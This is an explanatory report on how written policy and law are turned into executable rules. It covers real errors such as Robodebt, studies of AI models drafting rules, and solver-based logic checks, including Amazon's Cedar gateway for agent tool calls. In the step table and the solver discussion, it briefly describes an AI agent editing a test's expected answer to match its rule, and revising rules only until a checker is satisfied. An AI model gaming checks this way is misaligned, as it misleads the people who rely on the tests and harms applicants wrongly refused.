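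A program compared the coders' files. The rules in these files combine terms, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "this is a computer program", into conditions and conclusions. From the first week to the second, the average similarity of the coders' terms rose from 4.27% to 57.64%, but the similarity of their complete rules rose only from 0% to 1.01%.

The jump in shared terms is weaker evidence than it looks. The second week covered different sections of the Act, on what copyright is and how people infringe it, and these may have been easier to encode in the same way. Witt and colleagues chose new sections so that the coders would not just get used to the text, and they accept that this rules out comparing the weeks directly. The study also had no group that skipped the meeting, and people who have just written a shared list of names will naturally use the same names.

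Much of the disagreement in the first week was about wording. When the researchers tidied up the names and repaired rules that would not run, similarity rose to 39.62% for terms and 16.85% for rules. The same corrections raised the second week's figures to 84.86% for terms and 38.72% for rules.

Most rules still differed, but some differences do not change the result in any case. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two. Witt and colleagues ran only preliminary tests against court decisions, so their percentages do not measure how often two versions would produce different results in a case.

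Some differences were more serious. The section on research and study lists five matters that a decision-maker must consider, and one coder did not mark them as obligations. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print, only one coder included a line for how substantial a part of the work someone copied. The other two agreed with each other but were both wrong, unless they dealt with it elsewhere.

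Agreement between coders does not show that their interpretation is correct. If the coders had settled on a mistaken definition at their meeting, their similarity would have risen just as much. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) makes the related point that a program can score well because it matches the grader's reading of the law, even if that reading is wrong.

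### Five kinds of translation error

The experiments involved prototypes that nobody used. The following errors come from real systems, and the table gives each a name.

| Error | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Invented condition | The software uses a criterion that the policy does not contain | Colorado's question about begging |
| Wrong calculation | The software works out an amount in a way the law does not allow | Australia's Robodebt scheme |
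| Missed category | The software fails to apply a rule that covers the person | Marie Noon's Medicaid denial in Michigan |
| Lost exception | The software applies a general rule without one of its exceptions | French family benefits overseas |
| Ambiguity settled silently | Somebody picks one reading and the choice goes unnoticed | Vote counting in New South Wales |

Colorado's benefits system asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Danielle Citron, report that the word appears in no law or administrative guidance for the program. They do not report what the system did with the answer, but the question alone might put off someone who needs help. The postcode list in the hardship plan is the same kind of error, an invented condition. This kind is probably the easiest to find, because an auditor can check which passage of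 the policy requires each input.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments the government believed it had overpaid. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran until late 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that people on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and the system compared these reports with fortnightly averages of their yearly earnings from tax records. The agency responsible, Services Australia, acknowledges that it calculated some debts from these averages.

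Income averaging fails for anyone whose income changes during the year. Deanna Amato worked full time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student allowance. Suppose someone in her position earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards. Averaging gives $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person would truthfully report no income in the 13 fortnights on the allowance, but the system would count $1,000 as unreported in each one and could raise a debt. Amato brought a test case in 2019, and the government then admitted that the scheme was unlawful, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

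According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided in 2020 to cancel every debt based even partly on averaging. The cost to the government has exceeded A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Robodebt's legal errors may have been less inadvertent than Witt and colleagues suggest. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about income averaging in 2017 (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). By then the scheme had already faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. Averaging was central to the design, so a careful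 programmer would have implemented it faithfully. An auditor who compared the code only with the agency's specification might have found nothing wrong, because the specification itself conflicted with the law.

The cause of the Michigan error is harder to identify. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* reports that Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after she lost her private insurance. She qualified under a program for disabled people who work. Medicaid is supposed to count only half of some disabled people's earnings. The state's system, which Deloitte runs, did not register her as disabled, used the wrong income formula and calculated that her income was too high. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines before the state reversed its decision in January.

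Noon's lawyer believes that the state already had the information it needed and the system failed to use it. Her organization hears of perhaps two or three similar denials a month. Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and Michigan says it knows of no widespread or systemic problem. A few calls a month can't establish how common the error is. An outsider also can't tell whether the fault was in a rule or a missing marker on Noon's file, although the Tennessee ruling shows that a missing marker can stop the right rule from running.

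Disabled people in Michigan and Texas have also ended up in the wrong program. Mental-health advocates told Michigan in 2024 that its system was automatically enrolling some disabled people in a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. In January 2025 the state changed the system to consider every other kind of coverage first, but it says this did not correct an error. In 2023 Texas put Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery, into a limited women's health program. The state admits that it enrolled her by mistake but denies that she lost coverage, which her lawyer disputes. KFF Health News does not establish the cause in either state. The software may have stopped at the first program a person qualified for, as a decision table does when an early row matches, and Michigan's change would prevent that.

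OpenFisca's code for French family benefits omitted an exception in the law. The benefits are lower for households above an income limit, but the limit does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. Merigoux and colleagues had compared the results of their own Catala program with those of the official benefits simulator, which uses OpenFisca, and found no differences, presumably because none of their test households was a one-child family overseas. They found the omission only when they read the source code, and OpenFisca's developers then fixed it.

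Some exceptions appear outside a law's main text. South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium-sized business in 2015, but a provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that qualified under the old definition keep their status until March 2018. A programmer who reads only the definition would apply the new limits to these firms three years too early. Bae compared his encoding of the law with the status that listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 yearly records. Adding this provision raised the agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%, which removed roughly a third of the mismatches.

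Elections offer good evidence of how ambiguities in law are silently settled when the law is turned into code, because anyone can recount published votes. In New South Wales, the law on council elections did not make clear which transfer of votes counted as the last one when several candidates won at the same stage. The official specification contradicted itself, the certified software followed the defective version, and this changed the result of a real council election. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) describes this case as the closest precedent for its study of Italy's 2022 general election.

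Italian law distributes a party's seats among 27 constituencies and skips parties that have already reached their national total, but it does not fix the order of these steps. Every word in the clause is clear, and the problem appears only when someone tries to run it. Coppola ran the competing readings on the real votes. Compared with the method officials use, working through the constituencies one after another, in the order of the official worksheets, would have changed four deputies. Reversing that order would have changed six. The national party totals stayed the same in both cases.

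Less dramatic choices of this kind occur in ordinary benefit rules. If a deadline falls one month after January 31, the programmer must decide whether that means the end of February or the start of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala that checks whether such a choice could affect the result. *Rules, Computation and Politics* finds that developers who encode French housing benefits make small, unnoticed choices by being imprecise, simplifying the law or hiding parts of it. The researchers had no access to the agency's code and reconstructed it from the law, so their work is better evidence of where choices arise than of what the agency chose.

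### Whether a clear law has one correct encoding

Many supporters of rules as code accept that vague laws are unsuitable for coding but think that clear ones are safe. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that people can turn tax and financial regulation into code, and argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are vague on purpose. The OECD's *Cracking the code* similarly says that prescriptive rules leave little ambiguity about what to do.

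Burdon and colleagues argue that coders have to interpret even when a text looks plain. They cite a two-sentence provision whose sentence structure alone allows 48 readings. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) adds that only courts can interpret the law authoritatively, and they do so only for provisions that people litigate. Many rules therefore have no official interpretation to check the code against.

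In the bankruptcy experiment, 13 of the 15 teams mishandled the part of the law on which courts agree, which shows that a clear law is not enough to produce correct code. The experiment does not show that this part had several valid encodings, because Escher and colleagues could mark those 13 tools as wrong only if there was a right answer. The copyright experiment shows that trained lawyers make different choices with the same text, though some of these choices affect only the form of the code.

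The Italian election is better evidence that interpretation is hard to avoid, because each sentence of the clause is clear but the outcome is still open. Section 121 of the US tax code is a milder example. To encode its first paragraph, Merigoux and colleagues had to decide how long a year is and whether the two years of owning a home must be the same as the two years of living in it. A regulation sets the year at 365 days, so at least the first question had an official answer.

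Clear laws can therefore be encoded correctly, but people cannot reliably tell from reading a law whether it is clear enough. An auditor should handle a coding error differently from an ambiguity in the policy. The hardship policy is clear about the number of defaults, so a programmer can correct rule 2. But the policy does not specify whether "owes more than $500" covers only unpaid utility bills or all of a household's debts. The agent's rules repeat this ambiguity, so whoever connects the word "debt" to a field in the customer database decides which meaning applies. The auditor should find out who made that connection and ask the utility's managers which meaning they intended.

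## How accurately AI models turn written policy into rules

AI models can write rules that nearly always run, but in published tests those rules often decide cases differently from expert-written rules. In the most direct test, *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote decision tables from Dutch environmental law. On average, its tables gave the same answer as the government's tables for only 51–53% of the test inputs. GPT-5.1 had its reasoning turned off and is now several versions old, so current models probably do better, but there seems to be no comparable test of them.

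### From the policy to a working rule set

An agent that receives the utility's hardship policy has to find the right document, pick out the conditions and exceptions, match them to fields in the customer database, write the rules, test them on some cases and fix whatever fails. Errors can occur at every step, and most do not stop the program from running.

| Step | Possible error | Does the program stop? |
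|---|---|---|
| Gather the source | The agent reads last year's policy | No |
| Extract conditions and exceptions | It misses the sentence about earlier defaults | No |
| Match them to data fields | It uses take-home pay, but the managers meant gross income | No |
| Match them to data fields | It names a field that the database does not have | Usually |
| Write the rules | It withdraws the disability exception after one default instead of two | No |
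| Write the rules | It calls a function that does not exist | Usually |
| Run the rules | It tests disabled households with no defaults or with two, but none with one | No |
| Repair failures | It changes a test's expected answer to match the rule | No |

Benefit rules can be hard to collect. Georgetown University researchers gathered food-aid and Medicaid manuals from seven states for experiments published by the Digital Government Hub. Georgia offered a separate PDF for each section. Some of California's Medicaid pages were scans, sometimes with revoked policy crossed out in pen. Texas's Medicaid guide left out the sections on income and resources, which were on another web page. An agent that read only that guide could write a program that ran without errors but had no income limit, or used one from the model's training data.

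Several of the manuals are more than 1,000 pages long, so software often splits such documents into pieces and gives the model only those that look relevant. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla and colleagues) compares several ways of splitting policy documents. Single sentences produced rules that lacked qualifications from the surrounding text, and whole paragraphs worked best. In the hardship policy, for example, the sentence on defaults says that a household loses "that exception", which can't be understood without the sentence before it. Even so, the paper's system sometimes dropped qualifiers, mishandled exceptions within exceptions, and missed conditions in other sections. People make the same kinds of mistakes when they turn law into code.

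Matching conditions to data is easier when the model has a list of the available fields. When GPT-5.1 had only the legal text, its tables for deciding whether an activity needs a permit used 14.3 inputs on average, compared with 9.5 in the government's tables. Graus then gave it the official inputs and outputs, which made the structure of its tables 37–54% more similar to the official ones. An agent inside a company can look up the fields itself, which should prevent invented field names, but it can still choose the wrong one of two similar fields.

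Repairs can also make rules worse. Datla and colleagues had a model criticize each extracted rule and then correct it. They scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the stated requirements resembled those in rules written by people. The corrections raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.54 to 0.56 but lowered the older GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.27.

### Invented functions and wrong meanings

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, James Wiles describes the results of asking ChatGPT to translate four English statements into code. The paper dates from August 2026, but Wiles used the January 2024 version of ChatGPT, in a single session with no repeated trials. The paper is useful for the kinds of error it documents, but it can't show how often current models make them.

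Before the first statement, ChatGPT wrote a practice rule about driving that called a function named ValidLicenseQ. There is no such function. Wiles considers this kind of error easy to catch because the code does not run. That is mostly right, but the failure may come late. A Python program stops at an invented function only when a case reaches that line, so an error in the rule for a rare kind of household could stay hidden for months. (Wolfram Language often just leaves an unknown name unevaluated and carries on, which makes the error less obvious still.)

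Three of the four translations ran and looked right but had the wrong meaning:

- **Leaving a room.** The statement was that people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave. The code told everyone to leave. ChatGPT had supplied four test people, and three of them really did have to go, so the results looked good. The fourth, Alice, wore a tie and was not blond.
- **A manager's agenda.** If a manager has to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. After three rounds of work, the code still never checked whether the person was a manager. ChatGPT had even noted beside one test that Dave was not a manager and that his case should create no obligation, but the code created one.
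- **A satellite's distance.** A satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

Wiles had accepted all three at the time and found the errors only while preparing the paper. The first two errors were visible in the printed output, where Alice's and Dave's results were plainly wrong. The error in the satellite rule would have been harder to spot in the output, because the code gave a plausible distance for a real satellite and a reader would need to know what the distance function measures. A reviewer who checks only that the tests ran would miss all three.

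### The Georgetown experiments

Georgetown's researchers ran four experiments between June 2024 and February 2025. The experiments covered Medicaid and SNAP (the main US food-aid program) in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, plus SNAP in Alaska and Medicaid in Oklahoma. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o, which is now far out of date, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The experiments are still useful because they separate several parts of the work of turning policy into rules.

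The researchers first asked GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about eligibility, without giving them any documents. Two people who were not experts in the states' policies scored the answers from 1 to 5. According to the Digital Government Hub, the answers were mostly relevant and fitted the right state, but they averaged about 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. A manager who tells an agent to "set up the food-aid rules" is asking for all the criteria at once, and questions of that kind scored 2.0, while questions about a single criterion, such as income, scored 3.1.

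In the next experiment, GPT-4o received the official manuals and answered 19 prompts for each of 12 state programs, for a total of 228 answers. The answers were generally accurate but much weaker on completeness and relevance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn a summary into code, because a reviewer can confirm that every statement in the summary is true and still not notice that an exception is missing.

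In the third experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o for software-readable rules. When the requests were open-ended, the results changed with the wording of the prompt. The researchers therefore wrote a template by hand, with entries such as the income limit for each household size, and had the model fill in the values. Without the manuals, the model got 0% of the income and asset limits right in every state, but 100% of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. Access to the manuals improved the results.

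The template is a sensible tool, but a person had already done part of the task being tested by deciding which conditions the rules should contain. A model that fills in a template can get a number wrong, but it has little opportunity to invent a criterion. The Digital Government Hub also warns about conditions that depend on each other, such as an income limit that changes if a household member is elderly or disabled. A template with one box for the income limit can't record that dependency.

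Researchers tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o to write eligibility code from policy excerpts. A short prompt produced code that ran unreliably and gave wrong results. A detailed prompt produced partly correct code. A chain of prompts turned the excerpt into a summary, the summary into an outline of the logic, and the outline into code. That code did not run, probably in part because errors in one step carried over into the next. The detailed prompt had an advantage because the researchers wrote it to fix faults they had seen in the short prompt's code. They judged the results by reading them and did not count wrong decisions.

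*A Methodology for Using Large Language Models to Create User-Friendly Applications* (Ratna, Weeks and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with the same model. GPT-4o turned the public Medicaid web pages of North Dakota, South Carolina and Washington into eligibility programs for 7 to 23 cents per experiment. With suitable settings, Washington's programs needed no human corrections.

The difference may come mostly from the scoring. Ratna and colleagues measured how long one of them took to make each program work, and gave full marks to a program that needed no changes. If that person overlooked an error, the program could still get full marks. Public web pages are also probably simpler than the manuals Georgetown used.

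### Newer tests of rule writing

In December 2025, Datla and colleagues compared rules that an AI system extracted from four documents with rules written by people. The documents included the US health-privacy rule and part of the EU's AI Act. Two people independently turned selected passages into rules, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The AI system produced at least one rule for 55–76% of the passages where the human reviewers had found one.

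They also compared the contents of the rules, such as who must act, under what conditions and with what exceptions. A language model scored most of these comparisons from 0 to 1, and the average was only 0.24 to 0.30. They write in the abstract that the AI's rules "closely match strong human baselines". That might be fair for finding the relevant passages, but not for stating what they require. The low scores may partly come from different wording for the same idea, and from disagreement among the people, who agreed less about who a rule applied to than about which passages contained rules. The study doesn't show how many decisions the differences would change.

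In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o read US state laws on when companies must tell people about a data breach, and turn each paragraph into Python code that labelled its parts, such as obligations, conditions and exemptions. The code ran for 99.2% of the paragraphs, but GPT-4o got every part right on the first attempt for only 40%. It did worst on exemptions and on how one rule relates to another, the same two areas where the hardship plan goes wrong.

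When given three attempts per paragraph, GPT-4o produced at least one fully correct version for 62.1% of paragraphs. An organization would benefit from the extra attempts only if it could tell which version was correct. Singhal and Breaux could tell because one of them had already spent two weeks translating all 332 paragraphs by hand. Their code also describes only the structure of a law and does not decide cases.

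Graus did test decisions, using official decision tables that run on a Dutch government website where people check, for example, whether they need a permit or have to notify the authorities. Of the 95 sets of tables, 58 were simple enough to test on all the relevant combinations of inputs, 13,080 in total. GPT-5.1 had five attempts at each set. In its best attempt, it matched the official answers completely for 19 of the 58 sets and at least 90% of the time for 29. Its success depended heavily on which example the prompt contained.

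The appearance of a rule set did not reliably show how accurate it was. For wind turbine noise, GPT-5.1 produced tables with nearly the same structure as the official ones, but they gave the same answer for only 30% of inputs. The answer was yes or no, so random guessing would have matched about half the time. For alarm systems, GPT-5.1 replaced nine official tables with two, and the answers matched every time. An auditor who compared only the diagrams would probably have approved the wind turbine rules and questioned the alarm rules.

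The overall figure of 51–53% may understate how well the rules would work in practice, because every combination of inputs counted equally, even those that hardly ever occur. Also, 17 of the 24 rule sets that determine whether an activity needs a permit contained a placeholder that is always false in real use. Leaving these out raised agreement for that group from 43% to 57%.

A high score can be misleading. One of the official rule sets requires notification for only one of the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no answers. A rule that never required notification would match 15 of the 16, or 94%, but miss the only case where notification is required. A benefits agency has the same problem if it tests a rule mostly on people who clearly do not qualify. It should report wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

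In *PRIME* (2026), models wrote programs from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results, and the programs assessed 1,999 actual trial registrations. The programs ran without changes, and their errors came mainly from the rules in them. The study compared their results with those of an independent tracker that uses data from the same registry. This is a better check than another model's output, but the tracker's findings are not official rulings on whether a trial broke the law.

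### Models that judge cases with nested exceptions

The hardship policy has an exception to an exception, and many laws have longer chains of exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested whether models can follow such chains when judging individual cases. They gave models the text of the rules and an applicant's details, and asked whether the applicant qualified. The 225 scenarios came from two British citizenship requirements, a construction insurance policy and an invented law on spacecraft crews.

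The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. A 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies, but in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot every time.

| Model | Correct in March 2026 (of 68) | Correct in April 2026 (of 68) |
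|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made seven mistakes in March, each time rejecting someone who qualified. Simpson and colleagues repeated each of the seven cases ten times and got no correct answers, so a majority vote would not have helped.

The researchers then told the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now also approved 20 people who did not qualify, and its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. This was only one revised prompt, and another might have worked. Anyone who corrects an AI agent's instructions after a mistake also risks causing new errors, so they need to rerun the cases the agent got right as well as the one it got wrong.

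By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name and the prompt were the same. Simpson and colleagues attribute this to unannounced changes in the model. An error in their testing software could also explain it, since they had already corrected one result and withdrawn another that they thought probably had this cause. Either way, the March score was a poor guide to the model's performance a few weeks later. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

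All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops a rival system in which a language model writes the rules and a conventional program applies them. The program got all 225 scenarios right, but the rules it ran also defined the correct answers, so a perfect score was almost certain. People had prepared those rules in advance, so the result shows that the program applies rules consistently but did not test whether a model can write them.

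Aethis's software did write the rules in another part of the study, which used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal-reasoning tests. A language model extracted the facts and the program applied the rules. This combination answered 900 of 949 questions correctly, compared with 879 for Claude Opus 4.7 on its own. But 850 of the questions came from tasks that asked about a single clause, so the rules were simple. For the other three tasks, the researchers had seen the test questions while refining the system.

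Simpson and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that a model can reliably turn legislation into rules. Apart from their test cases, they measure a rule's quality mainly by a score from another language model. Independent lawyers have not reviewed the generated rules.

A model that misjudges the 59-year-old pilot might make the same mistake when it writes the rule, but it could avoid this by testing the rule on many invented pilots before anyone uses it. A perfect score on 68 cases also does not show that the model could write a rule that handles every other combination of age, experience and mission.

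### What nobody has measured yet

Most studies of rule writing used a single prompt or a fixed series of prompts, with models from 2025 or earlier. An agent that can look up database fields, test its rules on old cases and revise them should make fewer mistakes. There is little evidence of how many fewer, except in tax software, where agents can compare their results with existing calculators.

It is also unclear how well AI-written rules would work for the people they affect. Bae compared recent studies of executable legal rules and found that only his own checked the rules against independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of a law. The other studies used standards such as an agency's own code, a calculator and other encodings of the same law. Benefit programs change their income limits regularly, so an agency also needs to know whether an AI agent can update a correct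 rule set without introducing errors.

None of these studies reports how often a model adds a condition that isn't in the policy. The extra inputs in GPT-5.1's tables suggest this happens, but some may just split one official question into two. The studies also don't show how often added conditions disadvantage a protected group, or whether AI models tend to make rules harsher, as people did with student loans in the bankruptcy experiment.

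A fair comparison with human programmers is also missing. The people in the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues were inexperienced and had a very different task from GPT-5.1's, so we can't tell from their results whether people or the model would do better. A useful experiment would give the same policy to experienced programmers and a current AI agent, then run both sets of rules on the same cases.

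An organization can run a smaller version of this experiment by giving its agent a policy that staff have already encoded and checked, without showing it the staff's rules, and counting the cases in which the two rule sets disagree. Lawyers or policy staff would then have to decide which version was right in each case, because the staff's rules may be wrong too.

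## Checking the logic of a rule set before it runs

An auditor can find some faults in a rule set without real cases or the source policy. If two rules give the same household different answers, or no rule covers it, somebody has made a mistake or left a choice to the software. Programs can search for such faults across every possible household at once, and Amazon already runs them on rules drafted by a language model. A clean result means only that the rules don't conflict or leave gaps. These checks do not detect the wrong default count in rule 2 of the hardship plan.

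### Turning rules into formulas

Checks of this kind are static analysis, which means examining rules or code without running them on cases. The main tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any input can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and gives an example if one can. To use one, an auditor first rewrites the rules as formulas. For the hardship plan, let I be the household's monthly income, D its debt and k its number of earlier defaults, and let s stand for "a member is disabled". The conditions of the first four rules are then:

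- C₁ (approve): I < 3000 ∧ D ≤ 500
- C₂ (approve): I < 3000 ∧ D > 500 ∧ s ∧ k = 0
- C₃ (deny): D > 500
- C₄ (deny): I > 3000

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Rule 5, on postcodes, applies only to households that another rule has approved, so it runs as a second step.

The auditor also writes a condition, F, that defines which inputs are possible. Here F requires that income and debt are not negative and that k is a whole number from 0 upwards. Without F, the solver may report a problem with a household that earns minus $40. F can also be too narrow. Many records have blank fields, and in many rules engines a blank income fails both "under $3,000" and "over $3,000", so F should allow blanks if the database does.

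Each check is a question about whether some household satisfies a formula.

| Check | Formula for the solver | The rule set has the fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: no rule applies | F ∧ ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cₙ | an example exists |
| Conflict: rules i and j apply but give different outcomes | F ∧ Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ | an example exists |
| Rule i can never apply | F ∧ Cᵢ | no example exists |
| Earlier rules always catch rule i's cases (first match wins) | F ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬C₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cᵢ₋₁ | no example exists |
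| Rule i's condition is always true | F ∧ ¬Cᵢ | no example exists |
| Rule i is redundant | F ∧ (outcome with rule i ≠ outcome without it) | no example exists |

The solver treats each comparison, such as I < 3000, as a statement that is either true or false, and looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies the whole formula. An arithmetic routine rejects combinations that no numbers can satisfy, such as I < 3000 and I > 3000 both being true. If a combination remains, the solver prints numbers that fit it. If none remains, the solver has proved that no such household exists. This avoids checking households one by one, which would involve about a trillion pairs of values for income and debt alone if each went up to $10,000, counted in cents.

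Checking five rules takes a fraction of a second. The conflict check compares rules in pairs, so the work grows faster than the number of rules. Five rules make at most 10 pairs, and 200 rules make at most 19,900. Each pair is a small problem, so a solver can usually handle that many without trouble.

Rules that feed into each other need more careful checking. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) gives an abstract example that translates easily into a utility's terms. Suppose one rule classifies pensioners who live alone as vulnerable, and a second gives a discount to vulnerable households with electric heating. A third rule denies the discount to pensioners who live alone and have electric heating. The third rule contradicts the first two combined, but a reviewer can confirm this only by tracing how the first rule feeds into the second.

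Dyoub and Lisi also list circular rules, where each needs the other's result, and rules that depend on a fact nothing supplies. Tennessee's Medicaid system had a fault similar to the second, because the state had not properly loaded the markers for two disability categories. A static check would catch a marker that no part of the system can set, but it would miss one that is blank in people's files because a data transfer failed.

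### What the solver finds in the hardship plan

For the gap check, the solver looks for a household that fails all four conditions. Failing rule 3 means its debt is at most $500. With a debt that low, it fails rule 1 only if its income is at least $3,000, and rule 4 only if its income is at most $3,000. So its income must be exactly $3,000, and the solver might print I = 3000, D = 0. The policy covers this household, since it admits incomes of $3,000 or less, but no rule covers it. Depending on the rules engine, the household's application might cause an error, get no answer, or be refused.

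Changing "under $3,000" in rule 1 to "$3,000 or less" would close the gap, and so would changing "over $3,000" in rule 4 to "$3,000 or more". The solver would report no gap after either edit, but the second turns away a household that qualifies. An AI agent told to revise its rules until the solver reports nothing could stop at either one.

Even the better edit contains a mistake. A disabled household with an income of exactly $3,000, a debt of $700 and no defaults qualifies under the policy. But rule 2 still requires an income under $3,000, so only rule 3 applies, which makes the household ineligible. The gap check doesn't flag this error because a rule does apply to the household.

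The conflict check finds that rules 2 and 3 overlap. A disabled household with an income of $2,400 a month, a debt of $700 and no defaults meets both, but rule 2 approves it and rule 3 denies it. Every household that meets rule 2 also meets rule 3. If the engine stops at the first match, it applies rule 2 and the exception works. If denials always override approvals, no disabled household benefits from the exception. The effect of the rules therefore depends on their order, and an auditor who sees only a list of conditions can't tell what the software will do.

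A cleaner repair is to write the exception into rule 3, so that it denies households with debts over $500 unless a member is disabled and there is no earlier default. This removes the overlap and exposes the remaining mistake at $3,000, because rule 3 no longer covers the household with a disabled member and that income, and the solver reports a new gap. Broad refusal rules tend to hide such gaps. The loan table from Abedi and Jalali ends with a row that declines everyone, so a gap check can never find anything, even if the earlier rows leave out many good applicants.

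Some reported issues don't need fixing. Rules 3 and 4 overlap for a household with high income and high debt, but both deny it, so the only thing to decide is which reason to give in the letter. Rule 2's condition "debt is over $500" is redundant because rule 1 already approves every household with a debt of $500 or less that could meet rule 2's other conditions. The redundant condition is harmless and may make the rule clearer to a reader.

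Rule 5 could never apply if it were the last row of a first-match table, because rule 1 or rule 2 would already have approved every household it concerns. If it runs as a separate step, it takes effect and delays people in the listed postcodes. None of the checks flags the postcode list itself as a problem.

The logic checks also don't flag the default count in rule 2. A disabled household with one earlier default gets exactly one answer, a refusal under rule 3, which contradicts nothing else in the rule set. Rule 2 requires "no earlier default", which is as consistent with the other rules as "fewer than two" would be.

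### Amazon's checks on AI-written rules

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells these checks as part of AgentCore, a service for running AI agents. The agents act through tools, such as a function that issues a refund, and a gateway blocks every call to a tool unless a rule allows it. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what. They are more like the access rules on a shared folder than a benefits manual, but they can include business rules, such as a limit on refunds.

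AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a process in which an administrator explains in plain English what an agent may do, and a language model drafts the Cedar rules. Software then lists the available tools and their inputs and checks the draft against that list, which should prevent invented names. A program called Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a formula and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. Its findings guide corrections to the draft. When somebody attaches the finished rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks the whole set and blocks the change if it detects an error.

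AWS gives a refund rule for gold and platinum customers as an example of an impossible condition. The draft requires the customer's tier to be gold *and* platinum, but the writer meant "or". Nobody has both tiers, so the rule never allows a refund. Another draft allows a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100, or if the customer is platinum, so every order qualifies. A careful reader would spot both mistakes in a short file but might miss them in a long one.

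In the next example, one rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, and another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. Each rule makes sense on its own, but in Cedar a prohibition overrides a permission regardless of their order, so the permission has no effect. Rules 2 and 3 of the hardship plan conflict in the same way. If a programmer copied them into Cedar as a permission and a prohibition, the exception for disabled households would have no effect.

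Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a rule set, probably its most useful feature for an auditor. In AWS's example, a rule gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited-edition product. An editor then adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders that both include a limited-edition product and exceed 200 items. This narrows the exclusion, so the rule now gives the discount to more orders, even though the new text is longer and looks stricter.

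With q for the number of items and L for "includes a limited-edition product", the versions are:

- Old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L
- New: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The solver first searches for an order that the new version allows and the old one doesn't (New ∧ ¬Old). It finds limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, and AWS gives an order for 73 as an example. It then searches for the reverse (Old ∧ ¬New) and finds none, so the new version allows everything the old one did and more. The report to the editor lists the discount as "more permissive" and the unchanged refund rule as "equivalent".

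These answers are reliable because AWS kept the Cedar language small, with no loops, for instance. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, so the solver should find every real difference between two versions, report no false ones, and always reach an answer. *Cedar* (2024) adds that Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean, a proof-checking program, and proved important properties of the design. It also reports that Cedar decides requests far faster than two rival languages, OpenFGA and Rego. That comparison measures how fast rules are applied, which matters on every refund. The analysis can be slower because it happens beforehand.

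If a Cedar rule fails with an error when the engine applies it, the engine ignores that rule and decides with the others. This is cautious when the rule is a permission, but ignoring a prohibition can allow a request that the rule was meant to block. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. If the order date were missing and the rule failed, a separate rule allowing refunds under $500 could let an old claim through. The check against the list of inputs is partly meant to prevent such errors, but an auditor should still test a request with the date left out.

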